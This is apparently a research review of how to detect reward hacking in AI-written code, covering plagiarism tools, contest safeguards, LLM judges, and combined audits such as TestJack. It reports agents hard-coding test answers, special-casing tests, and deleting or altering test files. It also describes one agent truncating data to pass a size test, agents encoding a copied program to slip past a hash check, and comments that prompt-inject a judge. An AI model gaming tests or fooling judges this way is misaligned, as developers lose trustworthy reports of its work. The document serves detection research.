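| Two programs that GPT-4 wrote from the assignment | 21% | 20% | 29% | 28% |

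Adding useless statements to a copy made it look slightly less like its original than an independently written program did, and normalisation reversed this almost completely. Normalisation worked less well on two C++ assignments, at 39% and 43%, but adding match merging raised both figures to about 74%. Normalisation did not help with restructured code, which it was not designed to handle.

*Same Same But Different* (Maisch, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) addresses restructuring with a tool called Nocte. It builds a graph that combines the dependence graph with the syntax tree and the order of evaluation. It then applies 14 rewriting rules, such as turning every for-loop into a while-loop, until nothing more changes. With Nocte, the median similarity of restructured copies was 76 to 92 percentage points above that of unrelated programs, compared with 23 to 39 points with match merging. The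 researchers restructured the copies with a tool that made only changes Nocte's rules can reverse, so the advantage would probably be smaller with other changes. Nocte also made unrelated programs look slightly more alike.

No defence made much difference to code that GPT-4 had rewritten. Sağlam and Schmid describe a significant improvement, of up to 19 points on one assignment. Maisch and colleagues, a team that includes both of them, judge the benefit of every method to be limited. The second description seems more accurate, because the similarities of copies and unrelated programs still overlap. GPT-4 sometimes changed the algorithm itself or replaced code with library calls, and tidying the old structure cannot reverse those changes. More encouragingly for the detectors, GPT-4 disguised code less thoroughly than the automatic tools did and did not reliably keep the program working. But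 GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models are far better programmers.

### Comparing a submission with the tests

The most direct use of a plagiarism detector would be to compare a suspect program with the file of visible tests. This would not work with a token-based tool. A test file is mostly a list of calls and expected values, so its structure differs from the program's, and the tool discards the values they share.

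JPlag's treatment of constants is the most clearly documented. Prechelt and colleagues list changed constants among the disguises that never work, and call the tool's "complete ignorance of formatting, comments, literals, and names" essential to its success. (A literal is a value written directly into the code, such as 168.) Dolos, a newer detector from Ghent University, applies winnowing to syntax trees. In *Discovering and exploring cases of educational source code plagiarism with Dolos*, Maertens, Van Neyghem and colleagues (2024) report that it masks names, comments and the contents of strings, but do not mention numbers. Schleimer and colleagues explain how a detector can replace every variable name with the same symbol, but don't specify what MOSS does with numbers. Maisch and colleagues list literals among the details that token-based detectors generally leave out.

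Keeping the numbers would not help much with short answers, because 168 has only three characters, well below any sensible k, and Program B puts code between answers. Winnowing over plain text could find a long answer an agent had copied word for word, such as a page of expected output. With k = 20 and w = 20, it is certain to find any shared passage of at least 39 characters. The University of Waterloo's *Basics of Running Moss* recommends trying the service's plain-text setting as well as the one for the program's language. Compressing or encoding the stored text would defeat the plain-text check. For short values, a direct search for constants shared with the tests is simpler and more sensitive.

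Instructors often notice copying through a single odd detail, such as a spelling mistake that two students share. *Same Difference* (Green, Lane and colleagues) reviewed 29 approaches to detecting copied code and found that most measure how similar two files are overall, while none directly measures unusual shared elements. A stored answer is one of these elements. The 168 lines that Program D shares with the test file would be just as suspicious if the program also had 2,000 lines of original code.

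### Comparing one model's submissions with each other

A developer who asks a model for hundreds of solutions to the same task gets something like a class's submissions to one assignment. According to its documentation, JPlag compared about 3,600 large submissions, or 6.5 million pairs, in 15 minutes on a laptop.

Dolos shows the results as a graph in which each program is a dot and a line joins any two whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Connected dots form a cluster. Clusters are easier to read than a list of pairs, since ten students who share one solution produce 45 pairs but only one cluster. To suggest a threshold, Dolos compares each program with its nearest neighbour. The resulting similarities should form two humps, one at low values from independent work and one near 100% from copies, and Dolos suggests the value where the humps cross.

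Programs from one model may not form two such humps. In the table above, two programs that GPT-4 wrote separately were typically 21% similar, compared with 6% for programs by two students. For a spanning-tree assignment, the figures were 33% and 0%. A cluster of near-identical solutions could therefore mean that the model tends to solve the problem in one way, which may or may not involve hard-coding the test answers.

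Clusters could still save a reviewer time. Once someone has found a hard-coded program, its nearest neighbours are good candidates to read next, especially if they contain the same lookup code. The reviewer would first have to raise MOSS's limit on how many programs can share a passage. MOSS ignores passages that exceed this limit, because code shared widely in a class is probably legitimate, so it would miss a shortcut that a model takes in half its solutions.

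Reading one program from each cluster and trusting the rest would be a mistake. Removing the first two lines of Program D changes only three tokens, so the hybrid and the openly faulty heuristic would probably end up in the same cluster. The parts that don't match may be more informative here. Prechelt and colleagues mention that JPlag can also show where two programs differ, and for these two it would show the special case. This works only if the model has also written a version without the special case, and most differences between ordinary programs will have nothing to do with hard-coded answers.

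Another option is to group programs by their mistakes. Prechelt and colleagues note that instructors without a detector sometimes discover copying when two programs produce the same weird failure. Any program that counts 1,251 primes up to 10,000 very likely contains the Fermat loop from Program D, however the code is written. Programs B and C look quite different but give the same wrong answers, so comparing outputs would group them together, while comparing code would not. Graders can form these groups without knowing the right answers, although someone still has to work out which groups are wrong.

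### Comparing a submission with published solutions

Plagiarism detectors are best suited to catching the agents that Gui describes, which search a project's history for the official fix. The tester usually has that fix and can compare it with the submission. Both programs also contain the rest of the project, so almost everything would match unless the tester gives the detector the original project as base code, which it excludes from the comparison.

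Short fixes are hard to judge with a plagiarism detector. Two programmers who independently correct the same wrong comparison may well write the same line, and a one-line change is usually too short for JPlag to report. The record of the agent's commands is better evidence for these fixes.

Finding an unknown source is harder. JPlag compares programs only with the files its user supplies, which can include submissions from earlier years, and doesn't search the internet. *Detecting Source Code Plagiarism From Online Software Repositories*, a student thesis from Imperial College London, describes a system that narrows millions of public files to a few candidates within tens of seconds and then compares those in detail. Maertens and colleagues report that researchers have also used Dolos to compare code from language models with copyrighted originals.

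A match in a plagiarism detector shows where code came from, not whether it works. A copy of Program A would score close to 100%, while Program B, which a model wrote from scratch after reading three tests, would have no significant matches. A developer who used the detector to screen for hard-coded answers would therefore reject the copy of Program A and accept Program B.

### Limits on source length

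Contests also limit the length of source code, which makes precomputed answers less useful, whether or not anyone copied them. Contestants can run a slow program on their own computer and paste its results into the one they submit. Contest sites generally tolerate this within the length limit, which is 64 kilobytes on Codeforces, one of the largest sites, and 512 kilobytes on AtCoder.

A limit of this size still permits sensible precomputation. The prime counts at every multiple of a million, up to a billion, would take about 9 kilobytes of text. A separate answer for every n up to a billion would not fit, so the problem setter can rule out complete answer tables by choosing a large enough range of inputs.

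The length limit is much less useful for generated code, because a table of answers to the visible tests fits in almost any program. Real software also has no natural maximum length.

Isolating submissions, another contest practice, applies better to generated programs than plagiarism detection does. The judge normally runs a submission as a single file, with no network connection and no access to other files on the machine, so the program can't read the expected answers from the test folder or call a correct solution installed on the same machine. Most applications need some files and libraries, but a tester can supply those and block the rest.

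### Tests that stay secret until the end

During an ordinary Codeforces round, the judge runs each submission on a small set of tests called pretests. The contestant learns whether the program passed and, if not, the number of the first test it failed, but doesn't see the test. After the round ends and submissions are locked, the judge runs the full set, and only programs that pass it earn points. The problem statement includes a few examples so contestants can check that they have understood the task.

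This is held-out testing with two additional safeguards. The final tests run after the last change to the program, so contestants can't adjust their code to the results. Contestants also lose points for failed attempts on the pretests. This penalty matters because every verdict reveals a little about a hidden test, and a contestant with unlimited unpenalized attempts could work out the input.

Developers can easily copy both safeguards. A developer can give an agent a few examples, accept one final version, and only then run the tests that count. But failing has no penalty unless the developer limits the agent's attempts or lowers its score for each one. The tests also have to stay secret. Codeforces publishes its tests after a round, so they may be in the training data of later models. Testing a new model on old contest problems therefore requires new tests, and new problems would be better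 still.

### Hacking rounds

Some contests also reward contestants for breaking each other's programs. In an ordinary Codeforces round, a contestant whose solution has passed the pretests can lock it, after which they can't change it. They can then read the solutions of a group of rivals and submit an input they think will make one fail. The judge checks that the input obeys the problem's rules, then compares the rival's output with the official answer. The contestant gains 100 points for a successful "hack" and loses 50 for a failed one. Inputs from successful hacks normally join the final tests, where they can catch other programs with the same fault. In some rounds, anyone can submit hacks for about 12 hours after the contest.

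The scoring discourages wild guesses. If a hack succeeds with probability p, it gains 100p − 50(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above one third. Topcoder, an older contest site, awarded 50 points for a successful challenge in its "challenge phase" and deducted 25 for a failed one, so the threshold was the same.

Hard-coded answers would be an easy target. Almost any input breaks Program B, and a rival who knows about the Fermat test would try 341 on Program D. A rival who didn't know the test would still notice the special case for 1000 and could try a neighbouring number, which also breaks the program. A hacker who sees an open special case therefore knows roughly where to look for the underlying fault.

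Hacking requires people or models with enough skill and a reason to try. For generated code, a second agent can act as the rival, much like the system that Shi and colleagues built, which reads a program and writes tests to break it. The agents that Xie and colleagues tested produced many illegal inputs. The contest's scoring rule could help here, since an agent that lost points for illegal inputs might submit fewer. Using a different model as the rival would be sensible because two copies of one model are likely to share the same misunderstandings.

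The rival also has to be able to read the code. Topcoder barred contestants from padding their programs with unused code, partly because padding made the programs harder to challenge. A developer could apply the same rule to an agent and reject any submission that a reviewer can't follow. This would rule out a pointless hash in a prime counter, but it would also reject some legitimate code that is badly written.

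## How well do language models judge special-casing?

An LLM judge reads a solution and classifies it as legitimate or not, which is easier than finding an input that breaks the program, as a rival in a hacking round must. Unlike the automatic checks, a judge can use some understanding of what code is for. A good one might flag the Fermat loop in Program D even with the first two lines removed, when the program passes every static check. But its verdict is only an opinion, whereas the auditing agent in *TestJack* must support an accusation with a failing test.

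### What a judge reads and returns

The judge that Gabor and colleagues built for EvilGenie reads only the problem statement and the final program. Its prompt lists five illegitimate methods, including reading the test file and returning fixed outputs for known inputs. The judge reasons first, then reports whether the program is reward hacking, whether it is a heuristic, how confident it is, and which lines of code support the verdict.

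The prompt is ambiguous about special-casing because it lists "pattern matching on inputs" (detecting particular test patterns and returning stored answers) among shortcuts that may be valid. A judge could classify the line about 1000 in Program D as either special-casing or a potentially valid shortcut.

Other judges read much more, such as the one in *ImpossibleBench*, which gets the full transcript of the agent's work and answers with a single word, "cheating" or "legit". Under its prompt, it must choose "cheating" when unsure. Under other prompts, the judge must assume innocence without concrete evidence. The same model would miss more cases under that instruction and raise fewer false alarms, so any error rate depends on both the model and the prompt.

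Access to the tests matters especially for special-casing, because a judge that reads only the code can't tell which inputs were tested, and neither can ComPass. Gabor and colleagues describe a problem that asks for positive integers, but one faulty test expects the answer "3 0" for the input 27. GPT-5 added special logic to pass that test. The judges, which could not see the test, may well have taken the extra code for an honest mistake.

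### EvilGenie's 12 confirmed cases

Of EvilGenie's 154 problems, 145 have sound tests and nine are ambiguous. Each agent has ten minutes to work in a folder that contains the problem, a solution template, the visible tests with their answers, and the script that runs them. It can edit any of these files. The researchers hold back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten.

The May 2026 version of the paper gives these results for Codex (running GPT-5), Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) and Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro):

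| Outcome | Codex, sound tests | Claude Code, sound tests | Gemini CLI, sound tests | Codex, ambiguous | Claude Code, ambiguous | Gemini CLI, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% | 22.2% | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| Honest but wrong | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% | 22.2% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Hard-coded answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |
| Heuristic | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% | 11.1% | 22.2% | 0% |
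| Changed the test files | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Deleted the test files | 0% | 0% | 3.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 44.4% figure represents four programs, as there were only nine ambiguous problems. Gemini CLI deleted test files only after its programs had passed, apparently to tidy up, so the researchers don't count this as reward hacking.

They then compared seven judges on the 308 programs from Codex and Claude Code, 12 of which they had confirmed as reward hacking.

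| Judge | False alarms, sound tests | Misses, sound tests | False alarms, ambiguous | Misses, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

(The rates in the first table add up to 11 hard-coded programs for these two agents, and the number of flags each judge raised also fits 11 better than 12.)

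These are good results, but they come from very few cases. Only about four of the hard-coded programs came from problems with sound tests. A judge that misses a quarter of all such programs would still have a 32% chance of catching all four. Across all 12 cases, every judge except GPT-3.5 Turbo missed two or three. For two misses in 12, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 2% to 48%, so the sample is too small to tell which of the better judges is best.

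The true miss rates may also be higher. The researchers reviewed 27 problems by hand, mostly because a judge, a held-out test or a check for edited files had flagged them. They spot-checked some of the other programs and assumed the rest were legitimate, so a hard-coded program that none of these checks caught would count as legitimate.

Held-out tests added little. The researchers treated a program as suspect if it passed every visible test and failed at least one held-out test. This rule flagged 14 programs from the three agents. Seven contained hard-coded answers, three were heuristics, three were too slow, and one missed an edge case. By the paper's breakdown, the agents wrote 13 hard-coded programs in all, so the rule missed six. Three of those also failed visible tests, and the other three, all for ambiguous problems, passed every test.

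Three of Claude Code's heuristics passed every test on problems with sound tests. The held-out tests were chosen at random from the same suite as the visible ones, so they had the same gaps. If 0 is the right answer for 95% of the suite's tests with large inputs, a heuristic that returns 0 for every large input will pass ten held-out tests with large inputs about 60% of the time. A judge that reads the code can see the constant 0 regardless of how the tests are distributed.

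### TRACE and longer transcripts

Judges did far worse on TRACE, a set of 517 coding-session transcripts from *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, ICML 2026). Of these, 268 contain a hack and 249 do not, and the hacks cover 54 kinds of exploit. The transcripts average 26 messages. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them, under instructions to let each hack emerge gradually and to make the clean sessions hard to recognise as clean. Three software engineers reviewed the transcripts and accepted about 81%.

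The best judge, GPT-5.2, had a "detection rate" of 45% when it read one transcript at a time. Deshpande and colleagues define this rate as a macro F1 score, not the share of hacks caught. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of hacks that the judge flags), and the macro version averages the F1 scores for hacked and clean transcripts. On a collection divided this evenly, random guessing would score about 50%, and calling every transcript clean would score about a third. A judge that scores 45% therefore probably misses most hacks. Claude Opus 4.5 was an extreme case, with perfect precision and very poor recall.

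GPT-5.2's score rose to 63% when it could compare transcripts in groups. Opus 4.5 gained 34 percentage points from groups of ten. The judges also identified the kind of hack more accurately when most of the group was clean. Reinforcement learning often produces groups to compare anyway, because the developer samples many attempts at each task. One Program D would stand out among nine sieves, but the comparison would probably help less if seven of the ten programs had an exception for 1000.

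TRACE covers many kinds of exploit besides hard-coded answers, and special-casing seems to be one of the easier kinds to judge. For mechanical exploits, such as changing tests or targeting particular test cases, the judges mostly scored between 0.6 and 0.95 for naming the right kind. For exploits that depended on the wider context, such as misusing a tool, they scored between 0 and 0.4.

Deshpande and colleagues also read 34 transcripts for each judge to see why it went wrong. Judges often excused a hack because the user in the transcript had accepted the work, or because the agent had been open about its shortcut. They tended to dismiss degenerate code as bad engineering. When judges were correct, they had usually quoted a specific line and worked out its consequences.

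*ImpossibleBench* tested two judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, on real cheating instead of invented sessions. Passing an impossible task proves cheating, so no human had to review the transcripts to label them. The judges caught 86% to 89% of the cheating in 193 transcripts from contest problems. On 2,371 transcripts from the larger SWE-bench tasks, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%.

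In one missed case, the task was to stop Django, a web framework, from using two outdated option names. The altered test expected the value stored under an old name, so Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that gave the old name priority and called this backward compatibility. Opus 4 accepted the explanation, although its prompt listed backward compatibility as a possible excuse for cheating.

The false-alarm rate is harder to establish. The judges also flagged some programs that had passed the original, solvable tasks, but when the researchers read a sample of these, they found that most had special-cased the tests.

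### Why the studies disagree

Transcript length explains part of the variation in accuracy. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) puts several collections into one format and tests six fairly cheap models on 5,021 items with a single prompt. The best models were right more than 93% of the time. On TRACE and MALT, two collections of long transcripts with tool use, four of the models were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate, and the share of hacks they caught fell by 25 to 28 points. Quan and colleagues note that the kinds of hack, the labels and the file formats also differ, so length may not be the main cause.

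Even so, those four models were right on 76% to 83% of the long transcripts, more than half of which came from TRACE. Those results are hard to reconcile with GPT-5.2's score of 45%. Accuracy and macro F1 are different measures, but they should not differ this much on balanced data. Prompt wording probably explains much of the gap.

Detection also depends on how subtle the hacks are. About 40% of the items in *RH-Detect* come from School of Reward Hacks, a collection of short tasks whose prompts openly state the measure that a model could exploit, while TRACE was written under instructions to avoid obvious hacks. The *RH-Detect* category that includes hard-coded answers was moderately difficult, with accuracy between 79% and 92%.

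Quan and colleagues also varied what the judge could read. Their score is the chance that the judge rates a random hack as more suspicious than a random clean item, so guessing gives 0.5.

| What the judge read | Qwen 3.5 Flash | GPT-5 Nano | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole transcript | 0.977 | 0.816 | 0.779 |
| The transcript without the agent's reasoning | 0.950 | 0.816 | 0.849 |
| The agent's reasoning only | 0.645 | 0.588 | 0.655 |
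| Excerpts that the judge had picked out | 0.958 | 0.788 | not tested |

The figures for the smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, come from a larger set of items. The agent's reasoning helped the strongest judge slightly and misled the weakest. No judge did well when given only the reasoning. For special-casing, this suggests that a judge should always see the code.

People and models also disagree about what counts as special-casing. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tempts agents with shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed with each other on 93.6% of runs. On 25 deliberately difficult runs that a human also labeled, each judge matched the human label on 19. The two judges agreed with each other on 23 of these runs, but differed from the human on five of the 23, and using a second judge would not correct those shared mistakes.

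The definition in the prompt can also limit what a judge flags. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) found this in an experiment outside programming. An agent had to match orders with delivery records, and it could inflate its completion score by dropping unfinished orders. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught nine of 14 exploits and flagged one of 35 honest failures. With the same prompt, a small Llama model caught only four exploits. With a different prompt, it caught 13 but also flagged 20 of the honest failures.

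Kezendirane also tested a trick that no prompt mentioned: the agent raised its score by completing extra orders nobody had asked for. Gemini usually described this correctly but flagged none of the 30 runs, even when the prompt defined manipulation as anything that raises the score without real progress. In the repeat experiment, the small model flagged all 25 runs that used the trick and none of 25 similar but honest runs, but its explanations described things that had not happened. By analogy, a judge prompted to look for stored answers might not flag a fitted quadratic formula. A reviewer should also check the judge's explanations against the lines it flags.

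Most of these judges are old models. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tests the newest ones on identifying the commands that carried out the hack in each of 169 transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 all had F1 scores between 51% and 53%. GPT-5.6 Sol found 69% of the hacking commands, but only 55% of the commands it named were correct. Finding the exact commands is harder than judging a whole transcript, so these scores don't show that newer models are worse judges.

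### Judges in regular use

GSO, a benchmark of models' ability to make real software run faster, uses a judge alongside its tests. Shetty and Jain (2025) give GPT-5 the relevant tests, an expert's patch, the model's patch and a short list of criteria, then take the majority of several verdicts. By this measure, about 30% of attempts were hacks, and 18% of all attempts were hacks that also passed the correctness tests. The hacks included fitting the code to the tested inputs, storing results between calls and deleting features.

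Shetty and Jain tuned the judge by manually checking hundreds of flagged cases. That should reduce false alarms, but it can't reveal hacks the judge never flagged. Majority voting reduces the effect of verdicts that vary between runs, but it doesn't correct an error that the judge makes in every run.

ProgramBench asks agents to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that they can run but not read. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, October 2026) checks the results in two stages. A search first looks for patterns such as download commands and the original project's file names. Claude Sonnet 5 then reads the task's rules, a list of the submitted files and the matches, and answers "yes", "no" or "uncertain". The prompt states that most matches are false alarms and sets "no" as the default.

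This judge looks for copied, downloaded or wrapped versions of the original program, not stored test answers. It still provides evidence about deliberate disguise, because some agents extracted the original program and encoded it to get past a check that compared hashes. The researchers found the judge's quoted evidence in the log for 80 of 96 flagged runs. They compared another judge in the same paper with human labels, but did not report doing so for this one.

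*FrogNano* uses a similar method for SWE-bench Verified. Rules that take little compute flag suspicious runs, and a judge then discards the false positives. The judge reads only the flagged runs, so it can't catch a hard-coded answer that the rules miss.

A judge can also run after the tests. Zhang and colleagues used judges this way to review 453 GPU kernels. Each judge read the reference program, the source code and the measured speed-up. The researchers confirmed six remaining hacks, just over 1% of the kernels.

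AI developers also run their own classifiers. Gabor and colleagues report that Anthropic's classifier flagged 14% of Claude Sonnet 4's attempts on a set of coding tasks that invite reward hacking, while 5% failed held-out tests. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, both figures were 1%. Anthropic gave few details of the classifier and no data on its accuracy. The 14% may include heuristic solutions. On EvilGenie, GPT-5 flagged 4.5% of Sonnet 4's programs as reward hacking in the strict sense, and 25.3% when heuristic solutions were counted too.

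According to Gabor and colleagues, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported a 16.7% miss rate and a 4.6% false alarm rate for a judge reviewing GPT-5. METR found reward hacking in 18 of 789 runs. In a similar set, a judge with those error rates would flag about 50 runs, only about 15 of them correctly.

There is less evidence about what judges miss, because hardly anyone reads the programs that a judge has approved. One researcher checked 146 training samples that a judge had passed as free of special-casing, reading many of them and searching the rest for warning signs, such as the word "test" in the model's reasoning. The researcher found two or three special-cased solutions, or up to about 2% of the set. Calculating the judge's miss rate would also require knowing how many special-cased solutions it had correctly removed.

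### Judging disguised code

Studies of how well models understand disguised code give some idea of how a judge might handle it. In *When Names Disappear* (2025), Le, Pham and colleagues renamed the variables and functions in working programs. GPT-4o recognised one program as the game Minesweeper from its original names, but after the renaming it described the code line by line and no longer identified the game. Its scores for summarising whole classes (groups of related functions) fell from 87.3% to 58.7%. Its scores for summarising contest programs, which already had short, uninformative names, fell only from 73.4% to 70.1%.

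Le and colleagues also asked models to predict a program's output, which shouldn't depend on the names in its code. On contest programs, names made of easily confused characters lowered Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy from 80.2% to 56.4% and DeepSeek V3's from 99.3% to 91.8%. Misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers, lowered accuracy less, to 75.5% and 97.2%. Part of the drop may occur because models have memorized some answers and renaming makes them harder to recall. When the researchers changed the inputs, GPT-4o sometimes gave the answer for the old input, but less often after the renaming.

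*Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (Wen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is more encouraging. The researchers disguised short functions in five ways, including renaming, stripping out comments and adding branches that never run, then had seven models translate them into Python. GPT-4.1's success rate fell only from 92.9% to 90.0%, and Qwen3-Coder-30B's rose from 88.3% to 90.5%. Weaker models generally lost more; Qwen2.5-Coder-14B fell from 71.8% to 59.6%. Asking a model to tidy up the code first often made the results worse, because the model broke programs it could already have translated.

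Translation is a different task from judging, though. A model could translate Program C perfectly by copying its table and multiplication into another language, without recognizing that the table contains test answers. Judging the program requires considering why a prime counter would need a table. The disguises in both studies were also mild compared with a cryptographic hash or an encoded data file.

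A program's author can also try to persuade the judge in comments. Calling the stored answers a calibration table might work in the same way as the excuse about backward compatibility, and the author could even ask the judge directly for a favourable verdict. Gabor and colleagues mention resistance to this weakness, known as prompt injection, as one advantage of held-out tests. Removing comments before judging would help, though names and strings can contain the same text.

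There seems to be no published test that hides stored answers in programs step by step and measures how often a judge still finds them. Such a test would also have to disguise programs without stored answers in the same way, because otherwise a judge could get a perfect score by flagging every hash function.

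## How should the checks be combined, and can they be used in training?

Even a good check can raise more false alarms than true ones if hard-coding is rare. Suppose 1% of solutions contain hard-coded answers, and a check flags 90% of those but also 1% of the other solutions. In a batch of 10,000, it flags 90 of the 100 hard-coded solutions and 99 of the 9,900 others, so only about 48% of its alarms are right.

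A second check with the same error rates can sort these alarms. If its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first check, it flags 81 of the 90 hard-coded solutions and about one of the 99 honest ones, so about 99% of the solutions that both checks flag are hard-coded. But requiring both flags misses 19 hard-coded solutions instead of 10. A tester who worries more about misses can act when either check raises an alarm, which catches 99 of the 100 hard-coded solutions but also flags 197 honest ones.

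The calculation is simplest with odds:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (share of hard-coded solutions flagged / share of honest solutions flagged)

Here each alarm multiplies the odds that a solution is hard-coded by 90. The odds start at 1 to 99, rise to 90 to 99 after one alarm, and reach about 82 to 1 after two. But multiplying twice is valid only if the checks' errors are independent. Suppose both checks tend to flag legitimate tables of constants, so that the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms. Both checks then flag about 50 honest solutions, and only 62% of the solutions they both flag are hard-coded.

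| Share of solutions that are hard-coded | One alarm is right | Two alarms are right, independent mistakes | Two alarms are right, half the false alarms repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% | 89% | 14% |
| 1% | 48% | 99% | 62% |
| 10% | 91% | 99.9% | 95% |

Checks that use different evidence work better together than two language models that read the same code with the same prompt. Such models often share mistakes, as the judges in *BAITBENCH* did. Held-out tests wrongly flag honest programs that have ordinary bugs, while a search for shared constants wrongly flags honest programs that happen to contain a tested value. There is little reason to expect both problems in the same honest program. The two checks can still miss the same program, such as a heuristic that passes the held-out tests and stores no answers.

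The starting share is hard to guess, because a rate from one kind of task is a weak guide to the rate on another. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in 21 text games so that software could record with certainty when a model used one. Across 12 models and four kinds of shortcut, rates of shortcut use ranged from 0% to 60% and averaged 17.2%. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden file that contained the solution, but it exploited a bug in the game's code in 28% of its runs.

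In a separate experiment, models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones. A model that had used the shortcut once almost always used it again. If coding agents behave similarly, one confirmed case of hard-coding is a good reason to recheck everything else the agent wrote in that session.

### TestJack's combined audit

The fullest combination of checks so far seems to be TestJack, which Yao and colleagues released in October 2026. It audits programs that have already passed a benchmark's official tests. An auditing agent, running on GPT-5.5, works through five steps:

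1. It makes three copies of the project: one with the suspect program's changes, one with the reference solution, and one with no changes. Any official test that passes on the unchanged copy says nothing about whether the task is done.
2. It breaks the task description into separate requirements, typically 15 to 60 of them, and records which ones the official tests cover and which ones the program appears to meet.
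3. It looks for evidence of trouble, including code that no test runs, signs of hard-coding, and ordinary defects. Mutation testing helps it find behaviour that the official tests leave unchecked.
4. For each suspected fault, it writes a test that must fail on the suspect program and pass on the reference solution.
5. It gives a verdict, such as "sound", "incorrect despite passing" or "reward hack", and explains why the official tests missed the fault.

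A second agent then judges each new test against the task description. It is not allowed to use the reference solution to work out what the task requires. TestJack rejects a program only if the program fails a test that the second agent accepted, so every rejection comes with a failed test that anyone can rerun.

The reference solution and the reviewer guard against opposite mistakes in the tests. An agent writing a test from the description alone may get the expected answer wrong, and running the test on the reference solution exposes most such errors. But the reference solution also does many things the task never asked for, and a test could wrongly require one of them, such as its exact error messages. The reviewer's job is to reject those tests.

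Yao and colleagues applied the audit to 4,487 passing solutions by Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, GPT-5.5 and 5.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It rejected 1,545, or 34.4%. Across all attempts, including failed ones, the solve rate fell from 50.6% to 33.2%.

| Benchmark | Passing solutions | Rejected | Solve rate before | Solve rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 (43.5%) | 45.7% | 25.8% |
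| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 (29.2%) | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 (7.6%) | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 (18.2%) | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 (53.6%) | 35.4% | 16.5% |

The total depends heavily on DeepSWE, which supplied four-fifths of the rejections. On the other four benchmarks together, the audit rejected 18.6% of passing solutions. DeepSWE's tests were written by hand to avoid the weak tests of older benchmarks, so careful test-writing evidently wasn't enough.

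### Missed requirements and reward hacks

A rejection means that a program breaks some requirement of its task, and most of the published examples are oversights, so 34.4% is not a rate of cheating. In the Navidrome task, for example, a program collected the names of album images but never created the database column for them. The official test checked only whether the program collected the names.

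One of the examples is plainly a hack. The task involved saving compressed snapshots, and a test checked that one snapshot was smaller than another. The program cut bytes off the end of the compressed data until it was short enough, with a comment that began "Just force it to be strictly smaller". The result was no longer a valid compressed file, but the test didn't check for that.

TestJack has a separate verdict for reward hacks, but Yao and colleagues don't report how many solutions received it, either in the main text or in the appendix. They also instruct the auditing agent to choose the weaker verdict, "overfit and incomplete", when the evidence for deliberate gaming is unclear. The audit therefore gives a fairly good idea of how often passing programs are wrong, but almost no indication of how often they contain stored answers.

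### A cheaper audit with shared tests

Auditing each solution separately takes a lot of compute, and different solutions to one task often have the same fault. Yao and colleagues therefore tried a version that takes less. An agent first compares the task description with the official tests and writes new tests for the gaps. The system then picks a solution at random, audits it in full, and runs any witness tests it finds on all the other solutions to that task. It does this up to three times per task.

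On one task, adding a cookie store to the Python web library HTTPX, 42 solutions had passed the official tests. Of these, 11 failed the tests from the first stage. Audits of three of the remaining 31 then led to four more tests, which 13 solutions failed. One of the audited solutions lost a cookie's "Secure" setting when it imported the cookie, so it could send private data over an unencrypted connection. The official tests checked importing and the Secure setting, but never both at once.

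On the three benchmarks with enough solutions per task, the cheaper version found 72.4% of the programs that the full audit rejected. It cost $4,037, which was 84.6% less than the full audit, or about $1.40 per solution instead of about $9. Tests from the first stage alone found only 13.4%, so most of the benefit came from reading actual programs.

The reduced version's precision was 49.2%, meaning that the full audit confirmed only about half of its rejections. Yao and colleagues attribute this mainly to vague task descriptions. One task asked for a monitor that declares a website recovered after several successful checks in a row. When recovery needed two successes, all seven audited solutions reported a count of two on declaring recovery, while the reference solution reset the counter first and reported zero. The description allowed either count, so a test that expects zero passes on the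 reference solution and fails on all seven programs, though none of them is wrong.

Such a test does limited damage in a separate audit, but once the system shares it, one misreading can count against every solution to the task. Yao and colleagues sensibly attribute the failure to the description when it doesn't state a requirement and most models skip that requirement. This rule can also excuse real faults, since models may all skip something that a careful reader would have understood.

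Precision and recall here measure agreement with the full audit, and no human labelled the solutions. A witness test makes the verdict easy to check, but the judgement that the task required the tested behaviour still comes from a language model.

### An order of checks

The best first step, before any detection, is to harden the environment. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple hardening cut the share of runs with an exploit by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without reducing task success. Making the test files read-only and blocking access to stored solutions takes little effort and raises no false alarms.

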